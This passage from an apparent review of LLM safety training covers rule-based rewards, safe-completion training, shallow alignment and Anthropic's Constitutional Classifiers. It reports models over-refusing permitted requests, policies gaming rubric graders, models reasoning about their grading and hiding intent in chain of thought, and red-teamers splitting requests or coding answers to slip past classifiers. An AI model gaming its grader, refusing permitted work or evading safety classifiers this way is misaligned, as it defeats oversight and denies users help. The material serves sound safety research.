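Ranking responses by helpfulness alone would put the forbidden answer first and the plain refusal last. The rules swap the two, as the policy requires.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to examples rather than choosing them by hand. For each prompt, they had a model write four answers whose correct order they knew, typically an ideal one, two flawed ones and an unacceptable one. They then looked for the weights that minimise a hinge loss, averaged over pairs of answers:

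loss for one pair = max(0, 1 + total for the worse answer − total for the better answer)

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. In the example, the plain refusal scores 3.5 points higher than the forbidden answer, so that pair adds nothing. It scores only 0.9 points higher than the judgmental refusal, so that pair adds 1 + 1.6 − 2.5 = 0.1. Changing the weight for "judgmental" from −1 to −1.1 would widen the second gap to 1 and reduce that pair's loss to 0.

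Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough. Models trained with hand-set weights generally refused more permitted requests than those trained with fitted weights, though some were safer.

The fitted weights may misrank answers unlike the examples. With the weights above, a forbidden answer with a helpfulness score over 5.5 would outscore the plain refusal. Grading errors can have a similar effect. Suppose an answer begins with a refusal but then supplies the code, and the grader gives "refuses" a probability of 0.7 and "complies" 0.3. Its total would be 2.0 + 1.4 − 0.9 = 2.5, the same as for the plain refusal. Reinforcement learning tends to find such errors, as it does when it over-optimises a learned cost model.

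### Grader accuracy and human labels

The researchers labelled the propositions by hand for 518 answers to measure the grader's errors. They tested graders of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4. Average accuracy rose with size, from 43.78% to 68.05%, 74.84% and 93.63%. The smallest grader did worse than random guessing would on yes-or-no questions. The largest was right 99.60% of the time about threatening language but only 82.90% about whether an answer fully complied. The researchers also used these answers to refine the grader's instructions, so its accuracy on new answers may be lower.

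A weak grader mainly causes over-refusal. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for permitted requests, but in only 5% for requests that called for a hard refusal. With the largest grader, the rates were 1.5% and 0.3%. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer permitted requests and stayed about as safe.

The 518 labels are fewer than most human-feedback methods need, but researchers also had to write the policies and propositions and repeatedly correct the grader's instructions. The helpfulness score still came from a reward model trained on ordinary human comparisons.

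Human safety data can have flaws that are hard to notice in advance. OpenAI trained a comparison model on ratings from experienced annotators, and the first version refused every permitted prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the permitted prompts in the training data included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance caused the excessive refusals even though safety data made up just 1% of the comparisons. The researchers added refusals marked as bad and trained the model again. With rule-based rewards, the grader penalises unnecessary refusals as the policy produces them during training, so the balance of examples matters less.

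### The trade-off between safety and over-refusal

The main test compared three GPT-4-sized models. The researchers trained one only for helpfulness, one with the corrected human safety data as well, and one with rule-based rewards. Members of the team then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They considered that the models should answer 283 of the prompts and give a hard refusal to 70.

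| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages and treats them as equally important:

F1 = 2 × not unsafe × not over-refusing / (not unsafe + not over-refusing)

The rule-based model has the best F1 score, but it was less safe than the model trained on human data, which gave no unsafe answers. The helpful-only model also has a higher F1 score than the human-data model, despite being the least safe of the three. Weighting safety and over-refusal equally may suit mildly offensive content, where a wrong refusal does about as much damage as an unsafe answer, but it is harder to defend for instructions that could get someone killed. If a developer considers one percentage point of unsafe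 answers more than about 4.5 times as bad as one point of over-refusal, the human-data model is a better choice than the rule-based one.

The safety column also appears to include answers to permitted prompts, which makes the models look safer than they are on dangerous ones. The percentages and their standard errors fit 21 unsafe answers out of 330 for the helpful-only model, 0 for the human-data model and 9 for the rule-based model. If all of these were answers to the 70 prompts that called for a refusal, the helpful-only model answered 30% of those prompts unsafely and the rule-based model 13%. The rule-based model's F1 score would then be 91.8, almost the same as the human-data model's 91.7.

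Rule-based rewards seem to make better use of a small amount of human labelling. In a test on smaller models, a model trained with the human safety data cut to 518 answers had an F1 score of 81.5, compared with 94.1 for one trained with rule-based rewards. Different people labelled the data for the two methods, so this is only a rough comparison.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human data reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points in the smaller model, but also lowered safety by about three points. This could suit a developer whose model is over-cautious and who doesn't want to collect safety data again.

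### Tests that reuse the training rules

Mu and colleagues also ran automated tests, in which the grader checked the same propositions as in training but on different prompts. If the grader misses some kind of harmful answer, training won't discourage it and the test won't count it. The researchers acknowledged this problem and compared their results with those from other tools.

The researchers tested the models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The share of the rule-based model's answers rated as not unsafe was 96.03% using the training propositions, 95.90% using a separate moderation model, and 95.19% using Meta's Llama Guard 2. This agreement suggests that reusing the training propositions for evaluation did little to inflate the score on these prompts. The human-data model was safer by all three measures, scoring about 99% or higher. Scores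 for the helpful-only model varied much more, from 69.34% to 85.67%.

However, the researchers picked the 790 prompts with their moderation model, so the test was unlikely to include harms that model cannot detect. The human evaluation also used prompts picked this way. Its judges were researchers who knew the policy well and could catch the grader's mistakes, but they checked whether answers followed the policy rather than whether the policy covered the right harms.

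Over-refusal also depends heavily on the prompts. The human-data model refused only 4.5% of 198 questions from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions with alarming wording. In the human evaluation, which included the same questions, its overall over-refusal rate was 15.30%. Most of the extra refusals therefore probably came from the WildChat prompts, which were closer to the line between permitted and forbidden.

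### Harms that no rule covers

Rule-based rewards don't penalize a harm that no rule covers. In their experiments, Mu and colleagues used an example policy that covered only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and they say a real policy would need many more categories.

If a policy omits a harm, the system can reward harmful answers. Suppose the policy doesn't mention stalking and a user asks how to follow a former partner's movements. If the system treats this as a permitted request, the rules reward a full answer and penalise a refusal. Sorting errors can also lead the system to reward harmful answers that the policy does cover. Human annotators disagreed with 15% of the automatic labels that marked a training prompt as permitted.

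Some harms, such as bias between social groups, show up only across many answers. Glaese and colleagues found that training Sparrow to follow its rules could amplify this bias. They called the rules "not comprehensive" and said they needed substantial expansion before real use.

Broader principles could cover some of the gaps. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) compared principles that target particular bad traits with a single instruction to do what is best for humanity. The single instruction discouraged those traits almost as well. It could also apply to harms that nobody had listed, but the grader would have to decide what is best for humanity, and Mu and colleagues wanted to remove that kind of discretion.

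More recent evidence suggests that training can affect behaviour well beyond its examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that test traits such as honesty and caution, each with its own grading criteria. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

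In a stricter test, the researchers used only health conversations, and the model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. This makes it less likely that a missing rule leaves a model with no protection. But the criteria rewarded broad qualities, whereas Mu and colleagues' propositions describe the form of a good refusal, so a model that learns to turn down malware requests with a short apology may not learn anything about how to handle requests involving stalking.

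### Rule and rubric graders since 2025

OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini, and plans to use it in future models. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, still reports automated scores called "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse".

OpenAI's newer graders work from longer documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the whole document and a short rubric explaining what compliance means for each prompt. The rubrics improved accuracy, although in theory the document alone should be enough. Narrow instructions thus help even a much more capable grader than the one Mu and colleagues used. GPT-5 Thinking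 itself complied on 89% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%, though the prompts were simple, everyday ones rather than attempts to get round the rules.

Rubrics have also become a common training reward outside safety. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used them in medicine and science, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied how a policy exploits them in the same two fields. In the medical experiment with a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

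But a better grader could not make up for missing criteria. The three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged the medical answers by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because 90.2% of the rubric's weight rewarded things an answer contained, and very little penalised faults.

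OpenAI's refusal rules are less prone to this problem because they penalise judgmental language, forbidden content and anything beyond a brief refusal. The risk is greater for permitted requests and soft refusals, where a good answer must contain more and is harder to describe in rules.

One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the policy can't optimise for the same list every time. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. This addresses missing rules more directly, but it can only repair the gaps it finds.

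A model may also learn to take its grader into account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", where a model reasons in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model that does this during training could learn to satisfy the grader's questions without following the policy behind them.

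## Safe-completions in GPT-5

Rule-based rewards depend on sorting requests correctly. In August 2025, OpenAI published safe-completion training, a method that relies much less on this sorting. It scores the model's answer and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the content policy. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with two prompts that ask for the same technical information about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and the second makes the user's aim a little clearer. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first with specific figures and components and refused the second in one sentence.

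OpenAI had trained o3 to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. This works when a request is openly malicious, but it can fail when users hide their purpose or don't mention it. It is especially hard to apply to dual-use requests, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses and which are common in biology and cybersecurity. A student and an attacker may type the same question, and a model that can only comply or refuse has to treat them the same way. Refusing every virology question, for example, would stop the attacker but also deny the student an answer.

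If the developer judges the answer instead, the model can give both of them the general explanation and withhold the dangerous details. GPT-5 declined to give figures in response to the first pyrotechnics prompt. It referred the user to safety standards, licensed professionals and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. Under the new standard, called meaningful facilitation, an answer is unsafe if it would make harmful action materially easier. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing can all do this. For example, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves usually work, but it may not give instructions.

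Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give other people. A user who hides such a plan can therefore still learn more than one who admits it, but under the new policy they should get only the general information.

### Two stages of training

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about a written content policy before it answers. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own policy.

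The first stage is fine-tuning on examples. Researchers add the relevant policy to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it, and a reasoning model writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, judges the answers, and the researchers discard the unsafe ones. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it. Because the reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn them.

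In deliberative alignment, the added instruction tells the model to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues replaced this choice with three options: answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse with a short reason and some alternatives. In one of their examples, a user asks about walking out of a shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. The model declines, mentions the possible consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

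The second stage is reinforcement learning with a new reward:

r = h × s

Here, s is a safety score from 0 to 1. An answer that fully follows the policy scores 1, a severe or definite violation scores 0, and a borderline, low-severity violation falls in between. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1 and can be high if the answer is directly or indirectly helpful. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means supporting the user's underlying goals and well-being, for instance with a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives. When a direct answer would break the policy, the model can still earn a good reward by being indirectly helpful.

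### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

The two reward models receive the prompt and the final answer, but not the chain of thought. Rewarding clean-looking reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

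OpenAI has not always followed this recommendation in its own training. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some of the training for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

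The first stage of safe-completion training influences the model's reasoning, because the model imitates chains of thought that cite the policy. It may learn to mention the rules whether or not they affect its answer. The second stage does not directly reward this habit.

### Three rewards for the same answers

Safe RLHF subtracts a penalty whose weight changes during training, rule-based rewards add up weighted judgements from a grader, and safe-completions multiply two scores. To compare them, suppose a user asks how car thieves work, and the model might give any of four answers. (The scores and weights are invented.)

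| Answer | h | s | Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Penalty, λ = 2 | Rule sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Broad overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

The penalty columns use h − λ × harm, where harm is 1 − s. The rule sum is h minus 1.5 times the grader's probability that the answer contains forbidden detail, minus 0.5 times its probability that the answer refuses. The probability of forbidden detail is 1 for the full instructions, 0.3 for the slightly too detailed overview and 0 for the other two answers.

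With the adjustable penalty, the broad overview scores higher than the more detailed answer only if λ is above 1, and λ depends partly on the model's answers to unrelated questions. The rule sum also gives the broad overview the higher score, but only because the grader assigned a high enough probability that the more detailed answer contained forbidden detail. If the grader had put that probability at 0.1, the more detailed answer would have scored 0.75, which is higher than the overview's score.

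The product improves on a sum because it has no weight to set and gives full instructions a reward of zero, however helpful they are. But it does not forbid mild violations. The slightly too detailed overview scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which beats the fully safe overview at 0.60. The reward is therefore looser than the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, which is to maximise helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints".

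A violating answer beats a fully safe one whenever:

s of the violating answer > h of the safe answer / h of the violating answer

In the example, the threshold is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. If the only safe response is a refusal with a helpfulness of 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.22, so a much more serious violation would score higher than the refusal. The product therefore allows the most harm when the safe answer is least useful, which will often be the case for dangerous requests. If good alternatives raise the refusal's helpfulness to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.56, so indirect helpfulness contributes a lot to the model's safety as well as making refusals more pleasant to read.

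Under the product, a harmful answer also cannot score lower than a useless one, because full instructions and a refusal with no helpfulness both score 0. In the table, the bare refusal scores only 0.10 higher than the full instructions, compared with 1.10 higher under the penalty with λ = 2.

A developer could make the product stricter by squaring the safety score. The slightly too detailed overview would then receive 0.9 × 0.49 ≈ 0.44, less than the broad one. How often the real reward favours such answers depends on how quickly the safety score falls for borderline content, which Yuan and colleagues don't report.

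### Results on ChatGPT prompts

Yuan and colleagues ran two comparisons. In the controlled one, they gave one model refusal training and another safe-completion training. Both models had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, in a setup similar to that of OpenAI's o4-mini. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This comparison is more realistic because both models are released products, but it can't isolate the effect of the safety training because they differ in many other ways.

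Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity. A reasoning model labelled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious and marked each answer safe or unsafe under the policy. It then rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

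Helpfulness rose in both comparisons. The controlled model's gains were small on benign and dual-use prompts but more than a point on malicious ones. The larger gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could gain a point on malicious prompts just by adding sensible advice to its refusals. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1, and a response that gives no direct help but teaches the user something about safety scores 2.

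The controlled comparison is good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the two scores, because the fine-tuning examples changed too.

To check the automated grader, the group also ran a human evaluation. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing the policy or knowing which model had written each answer.

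| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. In the controlled comparison, the share of answers they rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, was a third lower for the safe-completion model. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. Still, reviewers considered about one in ten of the safe-completion models' answers unsafe or borderline unsafe. The reviewers had done well on other knowledge work but weren't necessarily specialists, and a layperson may not be able to tell whether a technical answer would work.

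The prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, and the group reported no separate test with jailbreaks. The results are therefore better evidence of how the model responds to typical users than of how it responds to someone determined to misuse it.

### The severity of the remaining failures

The product reward penalizes severe violations far more than mild ones, so a model trained on it should give less harmful answers when it fails. Yuan and colleagues checked this by having a reasoning model rate the harmfulness of unsafe answers as negligible, low, moderate or high. The rating combined how severe the harm could be with how likely it was, and the grader didn't have the content policy.

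In both comparisons, the safe-completion models' unsafe answers were less severe on average. Severe answers also made up a smaller share of all answers, so the lower average was not just the result of adding trivial violations. In one category, illicit requests with malicious intent, the controlled safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal model. The researchers think the additional failures were probably low-severity, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates mild violations.

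Severity matters most in biology, where a detailed answer to an innocent-looking question could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI tested all four models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some that only looked dangerous. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training matched refusal training on safety and was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 Thinking did substantially better than o3 on both safety and helpfulness.

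Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe biology answers, 14.7% were rated at least moderately harmful (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. This is a large improvement, but a single useful answer in this field could contribute to mass casualties, so a developer would still want to catch the remaining 14.7%.

### Offering alternatives without leaking harm

Other groups have taken up the idea that a refusal should offer the user something. *Oyster-I* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a model built mainly for people who mean no harm but are distressed or misinformed, such as a parent asking about unproven remedies for a sick child. Its training treats the conversation as a game in which the model moves first and must anticipate the user's reaction. A flat refusal might send the parent to a less careful source, so the model should acknowledge the worry and suggest something safer. Unlike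 safe-completion training, this approach relies heavily on working out the user's intent.

On the group's benchmark, GPT-5 scored higher than Oyster-I for constructive answers, 0.6075 against 0.5627. But Oyster-I was safe on 93.94% of high-risk queries and GPT-5 on 79.00%. This suggests that GPT-5's constructive answers are sometimes unsafe. However, Alibaba's researchers built both the benchmark and Oyster-I, and their standard for a safe answer may differ from OpenAI's.

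*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce similar behaviour without training the model, by changing its activations as it writes. Its "refusal" direction is the average difference between activations on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmful prompts that it answered. Its "alternative" direction comes from comparing explained refusals with bare ones. If a prompt's activations line up with the refusal direction, the system adds both directions to the model's activations. The refusal part starts strong and fades while the alternative part grows, so the response should begin by declining and then become constructive.

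On Llama-3.1, an open model that usually gave short refusals, the method raised the share of responses offering a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. But among responses with an alternative, the share containing unsafe material also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Together, these changes raised the share of all responses that offered an alternative and contained unsafe material from about 2% to about 11%. On Qwen2.5, which already offered alternatives most of the time, the share offering a safe alternative fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

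The Llama result illustrates a risk in any method that encourages a model to do more than refuse. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the model can include harmful information while redirecting the user. Safe-completion training at least scores the finished answer for safety and lowers the reward when that happens, whereas ALTSTEER has no such check.

### Why training does not bind a model in use

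Once training ends, nothing calculates h or s for a new answer or stops one that would have scored zero. The model has only the tendencies it learned, which are most reliable on prompts like those in training.

Even a strong tendency to answer safely leaves some risk, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 tries. If people ask that question 1,000 times, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation for models still in its research phase, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

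Safety training can also be shallower than it looks. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that it mostly changed the first few tokens of a response, the pieces of text a model generates one at a time. The model became much more likely to open with a refusal, but its later predictions stayed close to those of the model before safety training. If a response began some other way, the training did little to prevent a harmful answer.

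*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to how models generate text. Each token has to fit what came before, so a response that starts as a refusal or a harmful answer tends to continue that way. Training can therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening. The same tendency may create weaknesses beyond the opening.

Researchers have since tried to make safety training affect later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides training into stages. Averaged over three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary direct preference optimisation between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded. The models also better resisted attacks that bypassed the opening of the response.

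*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models often have the information they need to recognize harmful content but don't act on it. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a harmful response, the model was more likely to refuse than when they had it check the prompt alone. A linear probe could distinguish harmful from harmless content using the model's activations at that marker.

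A third approach is to have the model assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), training changed the model's predictions throughout this assessment, not only at the first few tokens, and changed them most near the decision. But overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe. The reply therefore still depended heavily on that one early decision, although training had also made the reply itself somewhat more resistant.

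GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, and its safety score covers the whole answer, so its training should affect more than the opening words, but Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether it does.

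## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Safety training makes a model tend to behave safely but doesn't guarantee that it will, so Anthropic also monitors its Claude models with a system called Constitutional Classifiers. The system screens for conversations that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic published the first version in January 2025 and one that needs much less computation in January 2026.

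Both versions aim mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that a beginner who wanted to make such a weapon would need detailed help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on only one question would be of little use to that person, whereas a universal one would in effect give them a model without safeguards.

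### Training classifiers from a written constitution

The constitution is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The chemical weapons version, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The permitted list helps the classifiers learn not to block everything that mentions chemistry.

Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that a language model writes using the constitution, whereas Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI used written principles to train the model itself. Sharma and colleagues used a model trained only for helpfulness to write questions in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. They then translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the content in many forms.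 They also used a language model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and added harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms.

When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new training examples, which is much faster than having people label thousands of conversations. But the classifiers learn mostly from harms that someone thought to list and attacks that a language model could produce.

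### Checking requests and responses separately

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier blocks user prompts that look harmful. It also blocks prompts that try to set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier doesn't receive the prompt and couldn't decode the answer.

The output classifier is a streaming classifier. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response. Users therefore don't have to wait for a check on the finished answer.

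Sharma and colleagues train the classifier on the running maximum of its estimates, meaning the highest so far, because stopping a response is irreversible. Suppose the estimates after each of four tokens are 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The system would stop at the second token, so the later, lower estimates would make no difference. The running maximum after each token is 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Training on it from the start can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token affects what the classifier learns, so they begin with the individual estimates and gradually move to the running maximum.

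### The two systems behind the 2025 results

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people to find security flaws. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They tried to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten CBRN questions, for a reward of up to $15,000.

A language model graded each answer against a list of the key facts that an unguarded model would give. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, although nine contained more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's to pass, no report contained more than five.

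In many of the successful reports, participants exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was harmless, and others got the model to write so much that it mentioned many of the facts listed in the grading rubric. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because a software bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

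Sharma and colleagues also estimated what this resistance might mean for a real weapons project. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers to every step of a ten-step project would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent. In practice, the protection is probably weaker, because an attack that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones, and the attacker can try again or look for a missing step elsewhere.

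The prototype was also too strict for public use. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and refusing that much traffic makes attacks easier to block.

Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers on a chemical weapons constitution with a longer list of permitted content. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks unlike those in the training data from 86% to less than 5%.

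The abstract reports the human red-teaming and the 0.38% figure together, but they belong to different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, while the evidence for the practical version comes from automated attacks. When the researchers applied the improved method to the full CBRN constitution, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is much lower than the prototype's 44% but more than four times the 0.38% in the abstract.

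### Judging a response together with its request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in further testing. Some attackers broke up a harmful request so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the request.

These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Under two of the attacks, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker would therefore get less reliable help than an ordinary user. But the difference between the two scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that weakens the model less.

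The remedy is an exchange classifier, which assesses the request and then, as the model writes, assesses the response together with the request. A coded answer may look innocent alone, but it is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code. Anthropic could use its existing input classifier as the exchange classifier without special training. Computation rose by about 50%, because a larger classifier now had to process the responses too.

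In the new round of red-teaming, participants tried to get the model to answer eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 such attacks on the older design and two on the exchange classifier, which received fewer queries. The rate per query was about half as high for the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

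### Saving the expensive classifier for suspicious conversations

Anthropic next reduced the compute required by running two exchange classifiers in a cascade, where the first uses less compute than the second. The first can raise many false alarms because each leads only to a check by the second, not a refusal.

The first-stage classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units on average. The first stage accounts for 77% of that because it runs on every conversation. The full system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, though a newer model and better engineering had already cut the second-stage classifier's compute by a factor of three.

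Most of the remaining cost was in the first check, so Anthropic looked for something cheaper to put there. It chose a linear probe, which reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. At each token, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results:

score = weight₁ × activation₁ + weight₂ × activation₂ + … + a constant

A score of 0 means a 50% chance that the conversation is harmful, +3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 calculations per token. Even a small language model with 4 billion parameters, used as a classifier, would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

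A probe can react strongly to a single odd word, so Anthropic averages its scores over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores +8, the average is (15 × (−2) + 8) / 16, or about −1.4, so the spike doesn't make the passage look harmful. If all 16 tokens score +2, the average is +2 and the passage does look harmful. In use, the system keeps a moving average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

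### Why the training loss is weighted

Each training conversation has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. This is a problem when a harmful conversation starts harmlessly, because the harmless opening is also labeled harmful.

Suppose two conversations open with the same paragraph about laboratory safety. One then turns to making a weapon, so it is labeled "harmful", while the other remains harmless. The model's activations are identical during the shared opening, so the probe must give the opening the same score in both.

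An ordinary loss weights all tokens equally. When a harmful and a harmless conversation share the same innocent opening, the loss penalises low scores on that opening in the first and high scores in the second. It is lowest at a score of 0, which means the classifier gives an innocent paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues instead give more weight to tokens with higher scores:

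weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens in the conversation

To see the effect, treat the opening and the ending as one token each, and suppose the probe correctly scores the harmful ending +3 and the harmless ending −3. These invented numbers give the following total losses for the two conversations:

| Score for the shared opening | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
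| 0 (50% chance of harm) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| −3 (5% chance of harm) | 1.60 | 0.10 |

The ordinary loss favours the 50% score, but the weighted loss strongly favours the correct low score. In the harmful conversation, an opening with a score of −3 has 0.2% of the weight and the ending has 99.8%. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless and still learn to flag what follows.

The weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily. If the probe gives one passage of a harmless conversation a high score, that passage gets most of the weight and the loss rises sharply. This suits a streaming classifier, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

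On about 7,000 red-team exchanges not used in training, the probe let through fewer attacks than the text classifier that uses less compute, and almost as few as the one that uses more. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made the probe perform worse. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers, even though the researchers had set all three to refuse the same share of ordinary chats.

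### When another layer adds protection

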